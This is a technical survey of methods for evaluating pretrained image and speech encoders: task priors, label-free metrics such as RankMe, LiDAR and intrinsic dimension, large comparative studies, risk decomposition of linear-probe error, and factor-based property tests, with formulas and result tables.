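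Priors over tasks cause similar difficulties for tabular models that learn from artificial tables sampled from them. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared such priors with the model and training budget held fixed, and found none that was best by every criterion. Some led to higher average scores and others to more stable rankings across tasks. Priors whose tables had similar summary statistics didn't always lead to similar performance, so it may be hard to judge a prior from its sampled tasks alone.

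### Tasks outside the distribution

Even with a perfect K, the distribution covers only labellings of one set of images. It excludes detection and depth estimation, as well as tasks on satellite photographs or tissue samples if the set contains neither. ImageNet accuracy has predicted results least well on these tasks, so the method does not address much of the transfer problem.

The sampled tasks also use a linear readout, so averaging over more of them still underrates a representation that encodes the labels nonlinearly. Linear probes can also overrate a representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* warns that a probe can be accurate while structure it ignores governs behaviour on new kinds of data.

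Molin and colleagues found that linear-probe scores can also be a poor guide to how well an encoder helps a robot plan its actions. On one benchmark, training with a kernel based on the order of video frames raised the planning success rate to 77%, from 49% for an earlier model. Yet their encoders didn't always beat that model under a linear probe, and probe scores didn't track planning success.

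### Whether an evaluation can cover all tasks

Dropping the prior and counting every labelling equally can't rank encoders, by the no-free-lunch argument. Take any two-class labelling of the training images and one new image. The new image can have either label, and a probe trained on the same labels makes the same prediction in both cases, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. Averaged over all two-class labellings, every encoder with every readout therefore scores exactly 50% on new images.

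The fit to the training images fares little better. If each label is a fair coin toss, the expected value of the lowest squared-error loss is

$$\frac{N-1-k}{2N}$$

where k is the number of independent features after centring. With 10,000 images and 2,000 independent features, this is 0.40 whether the encoder is DINOv3 or an untrained network. Representations A and C tie at 0.125. The closed-form score behaves in the same way at high temperature. The entries of a centred M add up to zero, so every encoder's expected score approaches zero as T grows.

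Some comparisons hold for every task. Molin and colleagues prove that one representation fits every possible target at least as well as another exactly when linear combinations of its features can reproduce all of the other's features. The three-dimensional representation (x1, x2, x1x2) therefore does at least as well as both A and C on every task. But A can't reproduce x1x2 and C can't reproduce x2, so each does better than the other on some tasks. The same is usually true of two separately trained encoders, because each has some features that the other lacks.

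Dominance also describes how well a probe can fit the data, not how accurate it is on new inputs. If a thousand columns of random numbers are added to an encoder's features, the new representation dominates the original, but a probe trained on it would probably overfit.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) is about training a model to serve many tasks, which is a different problem from ranking existing encoders. It formalises what it means for a model to extract enough information from data to minimise many losses on many downstream tasks, and studies the statistical complexity of doing so.

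To rank representations, an evaluator has to decide how much each task counts. A task prior spreads the weight much more widely than a suite does, but the choice of K and T still determines how much each task gets.

The evaluator doesn't need to list the tasks, though. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, studied how closely the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over a distribution of targets. They proved that this average depends on the distribution only through how strongly the targets for each pair of inputs covary. If the targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average equals, after scaling, either CKA or CCA, two standard measures of similarity between networks, depending on how the readout penalises large weights. CKA and CCA therefore average over tasks in which no pair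 of inputs is more likely than any other to share a label.

The same reasoning applies to how well a single representation fits its targets, which suggests a way to build a prior without using another encoder's similarities. For example, a hospital that has labelled the same scans for several purposes could set each pair's edge probability to how often the two scans received the same label. The resulting average would be weighted towards the hospital's past tasks, but the evaluator could list those tasks.

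## Judging representations without labels

An evaluator can also compute a score from the features alone, without using any tasks. These label-free metrics take minutes to compute and, unlike a task prior, don't require anyone to decide which tasks count. They appeal most to teams that train encoders on data that has no labels.

In the four-point example, representations A and C consist of the same four vectors, assigned to different inputs. A metric that depends only on the set of vectors, as these do, must give both the same score, even though a linear probe for x2 succeeds on A and fails on C. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a thought experiment in which a good encoder's vectors are shuffled among the images. The shape of the data stays the same, but a linear probe does worse.

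So no label-free metric can guarantee accuracy. A metric can still be useful if, among the encoders people actually train, those whose features have a certain shape also tend to do well on tasks.

### Effective rank

If all of an encoder's output vectors lie close to a single line, a probe has little to work with, however many numbers each vector contains. This failure is called dimensional collapse. RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, introduced, measures how far an encoder is from it. Let the rows of a matrix Z be the vectors for N images. Its singular values σ_k measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

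$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

The sum in the exponent is the entropy of the shares p_k, so the result works as a smooth count of the directions in use. According to *IConE* (2026), the count ranges from 1, for complete collapse to one direction, to the smaller of N and the number of features.

If three directions have equal shares of 1/3, the entropy is log 3 and RankMe is 3. If the shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy terms are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150. They add up to about 0.394, so RankMe is e^0.394, or about 1.5.

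Suppose the second representation gains two features of pure noise, uncorrelated with everything else and each with a singular value as large as that of its main direction. The five singular values are then in the ratio 0.90 : 0.90 : 0.90 : 0.05 : 0.05, and RankMe rises to about 3.5. This is higher than the score of the evenly spread representation, although the new features contain no information about any image. Rescaling can also raise the score. Stretching the two weak directions of the original second representation by a factor of 18 raises RankMe from 1.5 to 3, without changing what an unpenalised linear probe can do.

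A high rank should help because more independent features let a linear probe fit more labellings, as in the four-point example. This argument applies only to training accuracy, and according to Garrido and colleagues' analysis, the benefit stops once the rank exceeds the number of classes. They therefore call a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

The RankMe paper computes its score on the projector's output, using about 25,600 images. Public releases usually omit the projector, so anyone comparing downloaded encoders has to use the encoder's output instead.

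### The rate at which variance falls

RankMe is highest when every direction has the same variance. α-ReQ instead favours a particular degree of unevenness. It assumes that the variances along successive directions, which are the eigenvalues λ_i of the features' covariance matrix, follow a power law:

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2, it has a hundredth. To estimate α, the evaluator plots the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes and fits a straight line, whose downward slope is α.

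Agrawal and colleagues argue that the best encoders have α close to 1, a value that neuroscientists had also found in the visual cortex of mice and macaques. If α is much larger, gradient descent takes a long time to learn from the weak directions. If it is much smaller, their upper bound on the probe's test error gets worse. Real spectra only roughly follow a power law, so the estimated α depends on which eigenvalues the evaluator fits.

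### Using augmented copies to discount noise

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, tried to count only the directions that help with the pretraining task. Their metric requires several altered copies of each image, made with the encoder's own pretraining augmentations or masks. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the images' average vectors, and Σ_w the covariance of the copies around their own image's average, plus a small constant on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank of

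$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

with this matrix's eigenvalues in place of the singular values.

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 between images and 0.1 between copies of the same image, while a third is noise with a variance of 1 between copies. All three have about the same total variance, so RankMe on the copies gives about 3. The eigenvalues of Σ_lidar are 10, 10 and 0, so LiDAR gives 2.

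The method can't distinguish noise from a useful property that the augmentations change, such as colour. A watermark that survives every augmentation will raise the score.

### Spread, clusters and local dimension

Another family of metrics scales every vector to length 1 and measures how evenly the vectors cover the sphere. The uniformity score, which Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2020, is

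$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]$$

where u and v are the scaled vectors of two random images and t is a constant, usually 2. Lower values mean a more even spread. Wang and Isola paired it with an alignment score, the average distance between two copies of one image.

The Self-Cluster score uses the mean squared cosine similarity s between different images. With d features, it is

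$$\frac{s - 1/d}{1 - 1/d}$$

which is 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the vectors coincide.

Intrinsic dimension allows for curvature, which effective rank doesn't. Points along a coiled wire extend in three directions, but a single number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate each one. Their intrinsic dimension is therefore 1. The usual estimator, TwoNN, takes the distances r_1 and r_2 from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so if d is large the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. The median ratio r_2/r_1 is 2^{1/d}, which is 2 in one dimension and 1.07 in ten. The maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

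$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log\left(r_2(i)/r_1(i)\right)}$$

TwoNN assumes that the points are scattered at random. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) tests it on points placed at equal intervals along a helix. Each point's two nearest neighbours are then almost equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances approaches zero and the dimension estimate goes to infinity. The paper's own metric, IdEst, uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of lines between points that connects them all. The tree's length grows with the number of points n as n^{(d−1)/d}, where d is the dimension, so if m is the slope of log length against log n, then d = 1/(1 − m).

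Researchers disagree about whether a high or a low dimension is better. Mordacq and colleagues prefer a low one, because a known bound on a classifier's error shrinks as n^{−1/d}, where n is the number of labels and d is the dimension. With a million labels, this factor is 0.25 if d is 10 and 0.50 if d is 20. The bound assumes that the classifier fits all its training labels. This rules out a collapsed encoder, which gives every image nearly the same vector and would otherwise score best because its dimension is lowest.

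Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, prefer a high dimension, as a sign that the features distinguish many visual concepts. They pair it with cluster learnability, which they measure in three steps:

1. Group the vectors into clusters with k-means, using about √N clusters.
2. Treat each vector's cluster as its label.
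3. Find how often a held-out vector has the same label as its nearest neighbour in the training set.

Their combined score, CLID, rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the compared models, then sums the two. Including a model with an extreme value for either quantity can therefore change how the others rank.

| Metric | Input besides the encoder's features | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
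| RankMe | Projector output, in the original version | High |
| α-ReQ | Choice of eigenvalues to fit | Near 1 |
| LiDAR | Augmented or masked copies | High |
| Uniformity, Self-Cluster | None | Low |
| Intrinsic dimension | None | Disputed |
| CLID | Number of clusters, other models for scaling | High |

### The inventors' own tests

The original evidence for these metrics comes mostly from comparing encoders trained with the same method but different settings. In 2023, Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 encoders on ImageNet with five methods, including SimCLR, DINO and VICReg, varying settings such as the learning rate. Within each method, encoders with a higher RankMe generally had better linear-probe accuracy. Choosing settings by RankMe instead of the labelled validation set lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a point on average.

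Higher rank didn't always mean better performance. For example, among VICReg encoders tested on car models, the best encoder didn't have the highest rank. Garrido and colleagues advise against using RankMe to compare different methods, because rank isn't the only thing that affects performance.

Thilak and colleagues also tested newer methods and found that RankMe often did badly. They used Kendall's τ to measure each metric's agreement with linear-probe accuracy. τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows each metric's τ and the ImageNet accuracy of the model it ranked highest. "RankMe+" is RankMe computed on augmented images.

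| Method | τ, RankMe | τ, RankMe+ | τ, LiDAR | Best model (%) | RankMe's choice | RankMe+'s choice | LiDAR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 70.6 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 60.4 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

For I-JEPA, most of LiDAR's advantage over RankMe came from using augmented images, while for data2vec most of it came from the correction for noise.

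A metric with a high τ can still rank a poor model first. Thilak and colleagues also trained I-JEPA with 20 random combinations of settings. RankMe+ had the highest τ, at 0.90, but the model it ranked first reached 53.4%, while the best reached 69.0%. LiDAR, computed on the teacher network's features, had a lower τ of 0.86, but the model it ranked first reached 66.9%.

In some reported cases, LiDAR's correlation with accuracy was negative, mainly on VICReg's high-dimensional projector outputs. On VICReg's encoder outputs, the correlation (τ) was 0.81. Without labels, an evaluator wouldn't have known whether to trust the LiDAR scores from the projector or those from the encoder.

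CLID had a harder test because Lu and colleagues' 28 ImageNet-trained checkpoints came from many methods. Its correlation with k-NN accuracy on ImageNet was 0.92, compared with 0.74 for cluster learnability alone, 0.12 for intrinsic dimension alone and −0.05 for uniformity (with its sign reversed, so that a positive value would mean that an even spread helps). On seven other classification datasets, CLID's average τ was 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 for labelled ImageNet accuracy. Lu and colleagues warn that the score may not work for detection or segmentation.

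In June 2026, Mordacq and colleagues reported that IdEst had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with linear-probe accuracy across 33 models on each of four datasets. Models trained to match images with text were the clearest exceptions.

### An independent comparison of 260 models

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, August 2026) is the largest independent test. It computed seven metrics on 260 vision models and compared them with the accuracy of a linear classifier on six datasets. Of these models, 209 were supervised, 32 were self-supervised and 19 combined the two. The classifier was fitted by least squares with a small weight penalty. The significance tests accounted for the similarity of related models and the large number of comparisons.

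The table gives rank correlations with accuracy across all 260 models, and "ns" marks those that were not significant. NE-Sum is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest direction, so it rises as the variance spreads more evenly across directions.

| Metric | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
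| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.09 ns | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| NE-Sum | 0.23 | 0.10 ns | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.18 ns | −0.09 ns | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.09 ns |

Intrinsic dimension was the only metric with a significant correlation in the same direction on all six datasets, and lower was better. It was a strong predictor for objects and flowers but a weak one for scenes (Places-365) and satellite images (EuroSAT). Model size doesn't explain most of this, because after Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation stayed significant on every dataset except Places-365, where it fell to −0.02.

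α-ReQ did worst. If encoders with α near 1 were best, accuracy would fall as the distance from 1 grew. Instead, the correlation between accuracy and that distance was positive on three datasets and not significant on the others. The choice of eigenvalues also mattered. On Flowers-102, the correlation between α and accuracy was 0.32 with the main fitting range and −0.29 when the fit stopped halfway down the spectrum.

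RankMe looked much better within a single architecture. Arputharaj and colleagues split the models into ConvNeXt, RegNet, ResNet and vision transformer groups, and RankMe's correlation was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of group and dataset, compared with only 16 for intrinsic dimension. On CIFAR-100, RankMe's correlation ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 within groups but was 0.24 for the whole pool.

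Model size may account for much of RankMe's success here. Larger models in a family tend to have both more features and higher accuracy, and RankMe can rise with the number of features. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of features, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive and eight were significantly negative. This correction is crude and may go too far, but the results after it give little evidence that RankMe can be used to choose between two encoders with the same number of features. They controlled for parameter count when they tested intrinsic dimension but did not report doing so for RankMe.

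For the 32 self-supervised models, the results were different again:

| Metric | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.69 | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.88 | −0.52 | 0.28 ns |
| RankMe | 0.23 ns | 0.33 ns | 0.15 ns | −0.18 ns | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| NE-Sum | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.91 | −0.89 | −0.63 | −0.25 ns |

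Self-Cluster had the strongest correlation on all the datasets except EuroSAT, but its correlation was not significant on any dataset for supervised models. The paper's discussion counts EuroSAT as a sixth success, but its table contradicts this. Arputharaj and colleagues explain that many self-supervised losses push features to spread out, while supervised training does not. Among vision transformers, self-supervised models had Self-Cluster scores near 0, and many supervised ones had scores near 1.

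These 32 models are a small and uneven sample. They include several sizes of the same methods, and the list of models shows that at least three were fine-tuned on ImageNet after pretraining.

The table also conflicts with Lu and colleagues' preference for a high intrinsic dimension. This may be because their models were all trained on ImageNet, while the newer group includes DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on far larger collections. A low dimension could partly be a sign of better training data. Or dimension may help only among encoders whose clusters are equally learnable, which would explain why it did little alone in 2022 but improved the combined score. The comparison can't settle this, because Arputharaj and colleagues left out CLID, saying it requires labels, although those labels come from k-means. They didn't test LiDAR either.

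### Scores that inherit the probe's standard

All of these studies evaluate a label-free metric by how well it predicts the accuracy of a linear or k-NN probe. If the probe is a poor guide to generality, a metric that predicts its accuracy perfectly is an equally poor guide. This kind of validation also can't show that a metric is better than the probe, because any disagreement between the two counts as the metric's error.

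The choice of probe affects which metrics look good. When Arputharaj and colleagues replaced their linear classifier with a single-nearest-neighbour classifier, RankMe and Self-Cluster became significantly correlated with accuracy on all six datasets, and both correlated more strongly than intrinsic dimension did on Food-101, Places-365 and EuroSAT. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, did worse. On CIFAR-100, Food-101 and Places-365, its correlation was between 0.27 and 0.37 with linear accuracy but no more than 0.04 with nearest-neighbour accuracy. They conclude that the condition number had mostly reflected how their least-squares solver behaved.

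Good agreement with ImageNet accuracy is also weak evidence that a metric predicts performance on tasks that ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict. In Ericsson and colleagues' results, ImageNet accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.19 with segmentation performance. If a metric has a rank correlation of 0.8 with ImageNet accuracy, its correlation with segmentation performance could be anything from −0.44 to 0.74.

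In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed 16 self-supervised methods through training and found that segmentation performance peaked and then declined in all of them, even as classification kept improving. Existing label-free metrics correlated negatively with segmentation performance in their experiments, so a team that used one to choose a checkpoint for segmentation would tend to choose badly.

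Their replacement scores the vectors of image patches by adding their effective rank to a measure of how well their k-means clusters are separated. Both parts mattered. MoCo v3's segmentation declined because its patch vectors collapsed into fewer dimensions, while DINO's declined because its classes became harder to separate, which rank alone could miss. Choosing checkpoints with this score improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by 3.0 points on average. The score still depends on the standard used to validate it, which in this case is segmentation.

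In principle, a metric that ignores ImageNet's labels could help select better settings for other datasets than ImageNet accuracy does. Garrido and colleagues found one such case with probes on the projector's output. The SimCLR temperature selected using RankMe averaged 56.4% on the other datasets, compared with 54.7% for the temperature selected using ImageNet accuracy. But with probes on the encoder's output, the settings selected using RankMe did no better than those selected using ImageNet accuracy.

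### Spotting collapse and choosing between runs

Label-free metrics are most reliable as an alarm. An effective rank close to 1 means that the encoder has collapsed, and a team can find this out during training without labelling anything. A normal rank doesn't mean that training is going well. *FinRegimeBench* (2026) reports a test on market data in which five encoders trained for 500 to 1,400 epochs, with regular checks of how well clusters of their features matched known market conditions. For all five, the match got noticeably worse at some point without a matching drop in effective rank. Stopping when the rank first fell did no better overall than training to the end. The paper therefore supports effective rank for filtering out collapsed encoders but not for deciding when to stop. (Each encoder had only one run.)

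Rank can also mislead early in training. Thilak and colleagues found that I-JEPA's rank rose sharply at the start and then dropped, while accuracy peaked far from where rank did. LiDAR rose steadily and followed accuracy more closely.

The other good use is choosing between runs of one method. Mordacq and colleagues trained VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA with many settings, then used each metric to select one model per method. The table gives the ImageNet linear-probe accuracy of the selected models.

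| Selection by | VICReg (%) | DINO (%) | I-JEPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (best model) | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 |
| IdEst | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| RankMe | 69.1 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| LiDAR | 65.0 | 65.5 | 63.4 |
| α-ReQ | 53.5 | 58.6 | 49.0 |
| Worst model | 37.5 | 48.4 | 49.0 |

Selecting by any metric except α-ReQ avoided the bad models, but most of the selected models still scored 3 to 6 points below the best one. Selecting by RankMe did find the best VICReg model, but this is weaker evidence for the metric because VICReg's loss directly rewards a high effective rank. A team with even a few hundred labelled images could use a metric to discard the weakest runs and then probe the rest.

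IdEst saves time over a linear probe, but how much depends on how the probe is trained. Computing IdEst for a large DINOv2 encoder on ImageNet took 4.9 minutes, while training a linear probe for 10 epochs took 113. Most of IdEst's time was spent running the images through the encoder once. A probe trained on saved features also requires only one such pass, so where labels already exist, it can take much less time than this comparison suggests.

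## Finding out why a representation scores as it does

Two encoders can reach the same linear-probe accuracy for different reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which would lose less accuracy with fewer labels or improve more with another readout. One proposal splits a linear probe's error into four parts. Another measures how the features change when a known property of the input changes.

### Four sources of error

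In supervised learning, engineers routinely compare training error with test error. A high training error means that the model can't fit the task, while a large gap between the two means that it has overfitted. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, extend this to a pretrained encoder with a linear probe. They measure four error rates (risks) on ImageNet:

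| Risk | What the evaluator trains | Images used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | A whole network of the same architecture, with labels | The same training images |
| R₂ | A linear probe on the frozen encoder | The same training images |
| R₃ | A linear probe, leaving out 50,000 training images | Those 50,000 images |
| R₄ | A linear probe on all the training images | The separate test set |

R₄ is the usual linear-probe error, and it equals

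$$R_4 = \underbrace{R_1}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(R_2 - R_1)}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{(R_3 - R_2)}_{\text{probe generalisation}} + \underbrace{(R_4 - R_3)}_{\text{encoder generalisation}}$$

- **Approximation error** remains even when the architecture learns the task directly from labels.
- **Representation usability error** arises because self-supervised training produced features from which a linear layer can't separate all the classes.
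- **Probe generalisation error** arises because the probe learned from a limited number of labelled images.
- **Encoder generalisation error** arises because pretraining used a limited number of images. The 50,000 images behind R₃ are new to the probe but not to the encoder, while the test images are new to both.

The method needs no further pretraining, and R₁ can come from a public supervised network. However, public networks are tuned for test accuracy, so their training error is higher than the architecture's minimum. It sometimes exceeds the probe's training error, in which case the published usability error is zero and the four parts don't quite add up to the total.

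### Equal scores, different parts

When all of ImageNet's labels are used, SwAV with a ResNet-50 four times the usual width and MoCo v3 with a base-size vision transformer have errors that differ by only 0.1 points.

| Error (%) | SwAV | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Usability | 0.24 | 10.12 |
| Probe generalisation | 19.85 | 10.38 |
| Encoder generalisation | 3.67 | 2.36 |
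| **Total, all labels** | **23.76** | **23.86** |
| Total, 1% of labels | 43.80 | 35.83 |
| Total, 3 labels per class | 63.1 | 45.8 |

The probe on SwAV's features misclassifies only 0.2% of its training images but about 20% of held-out ones, whereas the probe on MoCo v3's features misclassifies 11% and about 21%. The number of features probably explains much of this difference. SwAV's encoder outputs 8,192 features, compared with 768 for MoCo v3, so its probe has about 8 million weights to fit to 1.28 million images.

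When labels are scarce, MoCo v3 leads by 8 points and then by 17. Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this kind of change from the four parts. If A, U, P and E are the approximation, usability, probe and encoder errors, N is the full number of labels and n the number available, then

$$\text{error}(n) \approx A + E + 0.49\,U + (0.51\,U + P)\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)^{0.15}$$

With 1% of the labels, the last factor is about 2, and the formula gives errors of 43.6% for SwAV and 39.3% for MoCo v3. This ranks the two correctly, but the gap is only about half the true one. With three labels per class, the formula gives 53.3% and 46.9%, which underestimates SwAV's error by 10 points.

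Across all the encoders, the formula explained 94% of the variance in held-out results, compared with 31% for a standard scaling law, but the comparison is uneven because the standard law used no measurements of the individual encoders. Anyone with labels can measure the low-label error directly, since a probe takes minutes to train on saved features. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence that the four parts mean roughly what their names suggest than as a way to predict that error.

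A low probe generalisation error doesn't guarantee good results with few labels. The base-size masked autoencoder (MAE) has a probe error of 9.5 points, lower than MoCo v3's, but its total error with 1% of the labels is 62.7%. According to the formula, half of its 20.4-point usability error grows as labels become scarce. Usability error also accounts for essentially all of the 10-point gap between MAE and MoCo v3 with full labels, which fits MAE's large gain from an attentive probe.

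### Results for 169 encoders

Dubois and colleagues applied the decomposition to 169 encoders, covering 28 training objectives, 20 architectures and seven years of research. Usability error was the largest part in the early years. It fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mainly through contrastive learning, and since SimCLR the largest part has been probe generalisation. Three ResNet-50 encoders illustrate the change. (RotNet learns by predicting how an image has been rotated.)

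| Encoder | Year of method | Usability | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet | 2018 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 0.2 | 59.0 |
| SimCLR | 2020 | 11.2 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| DINO | 2021 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 3.3 | 25.8 |

Among these three, all the improvement from SimCLR to DINO came from usability, while probe generalisation got worse. The later reductions in probe error came mostly from vision transformers trained with clustering objectives, and the study counts DINO as one of these.

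Usability and probe generalisation tend to trade off. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has a very high usability error but no probe generalisation error, because the probe does equally badly on training images and new ones. An encoder that gives each training image its own feature has the opposite problem, because a probe can memorise every label and learn nothing that applies to new images.

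The evaluator can change which features the probe uses, and so trade usability error against probe error, without retraining the encoder. For a transformer trained with the masked Siamese method (MSN), adding the average of the patch vectors to the class token cut usability error from 5.1 to 0.1 points but raised probe error from 9.2 to 14.3, leaving total error at 19.91%. With three labels per class, the class token alone was better by more than 4 points. For another encoder, MUGS, using 384 features instead of 1,536 lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% with all labels but raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labels per class.

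The trade-off also affects which encoder ranks first. CLIP's large transformer had the best full-label accuracy in the study, 85.0%, but reached 62.9% with three labels per class. An MSN encoder reached 79.9% with all the labels and 69.8% with three per class. The best encoder with all the labels was not the best with three per class in any of the five categories the study compared, such as ResNet-50s or small transformers.

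Increasing the number of features lowers usability error but raises probe generalisation error. The other design choices in this table lower at least one of the two without raising the other:

| Change | Usability error | Probe generalisation error |
|---|---|---|
| More features | Lower | Higher |
| More crops of each image in pretraining | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| Nonlinear projector | Lower | Often lower |
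| Larger encoder | Lower | Little change |
| Transformer instead of ResNet | Little change | Lower |
| Longer pretraining | Lower | Possibly lower |

Objectives that reconstruct the input or predict a transformation had much higher usability errors than the rest. The choice of clustering objective changed the total by at most a point. Pretraining on ImageNet-22K, a larger collection that includes the standard ImageNet images, sometimes improved usability but worsened both kinds of generalisation.

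These findings are mostly associations. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the encoders. The rest were public releases, which often differ in many ways at once. They used three statistical methods to separate the effects, but still say the results don't establish causation. The evidence is strongest for the number of features, because they could compare encoders that differed only in that number.

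The encoder generalisation error is also hard to interpret. It is meant to measure the encoder's advantage on images used in its pretraining, but much of it may come from differences between ImageNet's training and test images. CLIP's base-size transformer has an encoder error of 2.3 points, almost the same as MoCo v3's 2.4, although CLIP learned from captioned web images and not from ImageNet's training set.

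The method requires the probe's training images to be among those used for pretraining, which makes CLIP an awkward case and rules out the common situation in which a user applies a public encoder to a new kind of image. Every measurement uses a linear probe on ImageNet, so the decomposition can explain an ImageNet score but can't show whether the ranking holds for detection, depth estimation or tissue samples.

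### Four properties of the features

Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, propose measuring how an encoder represents chosen factors of variation, which are properties of the input such as an image's hue or the speed of speech. For each factor, the evaluator needs a transformation that changes it by a known amount. The framework measures four properties of the representation, defined below with E as the encoder, x as an input and T as a transformation.

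**Informativeness** is how accurately a probe can predict a factor, such as an image's average hue, from the features. The evaluator trains a linear layer or a small neural network as the probe and records its error.

**Equivariance** means that a change to the input produces a predictable change in the features. Formally, there is some T′ for which

$$E(T(x)) = T'(E(x))$$

The framework includes two tests. For parameter equivariance, a probe receives the features of the original and altered inputs and predicts the size of the change. For representation equivariance, a probe receives the original input's features and the size of the change, and predicts the altered input's features.

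**Invariance** means that the features stay the same when the input is altered. The evaluator measures it as the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered inputs, which requires no training.

**Disentanglement** means the representation separates the factors. The evaluator trains a probe to predict one factor, changes a different factor in the test inputs, and records how much the probe's error changes.

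The disentanglement test is looser than the usual definition, which gives each factor its own coordinate. In the four-point example, changing x1 alters one coordinate of A = (x1, x2) but both coordinates of C = (x1x2, x1), so only A is disentangled with respect to x1 and x2 under the usual definition. Yet C passes the test when the probe is a small neural network. The network can find x2 by multiplying C's coordinates, and this product stays the same when x1 changes because both coordinates flip sign. The test therefore measures whether a readout stays reliable when something else changes, which many users will care about more than separate coordinates.

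A more serious weakness of the representation-equivariance test is that a high score can mean either equivariance or invariance. If an encoder ignores hue completely, its features don't change when the hue does, and a probe can predict them perfectly by copying the originals. Comparing the score with the similarity between the features before and after the change would show how much the probe improved on copying.

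### Encoders that look alike on one property

Plachouras and colleagues tested image encoders, including SimCLR, DINO, MAE, I-JEPA, CLIP and supervised networks, on hue, saturation and brightness. They used JPEG compression to test invariance. They tested speech encoders on factors including speaking rate, pitch, noise and reverberation.

Encoders that scored similarly on one property often differed on another. Whisper, which learned to transcribe speech from labelled recordings, predicted speaking rate best, followed by the self-supervised HuBERT and a similar model. But adding reverberation changed Whisper's features little and HuBERT's much more. This difference matters for recognising speech in echoing rooms, although a readout trained on recordings from such rooms might compensate for it.

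Among the image encoders, DINO kept hue, saturation and brightness well separated, while predictions of one factor from I-JEPA's features often shifted when another factor changed. With SimCLR's features, changing the brightness disturbed predictions of saturation, but the reverse hardly happened.

SimCLR was best at predicting brightness and poor at hue and saturation. Plachouras and colleagues attribute the poor results to invariance learned from its augmentations. That can't be the whole explanation, because SimCLR's standard colour distortion changes brightness too.

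The choice of readout mattered here too. For a supervised vision transformer, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network reduced the error by 13 points for hue, 20 for saturation and 36 for brightness. Judged by a linear probe alone, the encoder would seem to have discarded colour information that it had kept in a nonlinear form.

The paper's main claim is that models with similar downstream performance can have very different properties. Its measurements show different properties but include no scores on ordinary downstream tasks, so they don't establish how similarly the models perform on them, or which property predicts success on a task a user might need.

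*Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to music models that output one vector for timbre (the sound of the instrument) and another for structure, such as pitch and rhythm. This separation is supposed to let a user change the instrument without changing the notes. To check it, the study compares a probe trained only on the vector meant to hold the probed attribute with one trained on both vectors together.

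SS-VQ-VAE had the best results of the three models at naming instruments, notes and chords. Adding the timbre vector changed its accuracy by 32 points on notes and 31 on chords, so the timbre vector evidently contained a good deal of information about the notes. Evaluating only the intended vectors would not have shown this.

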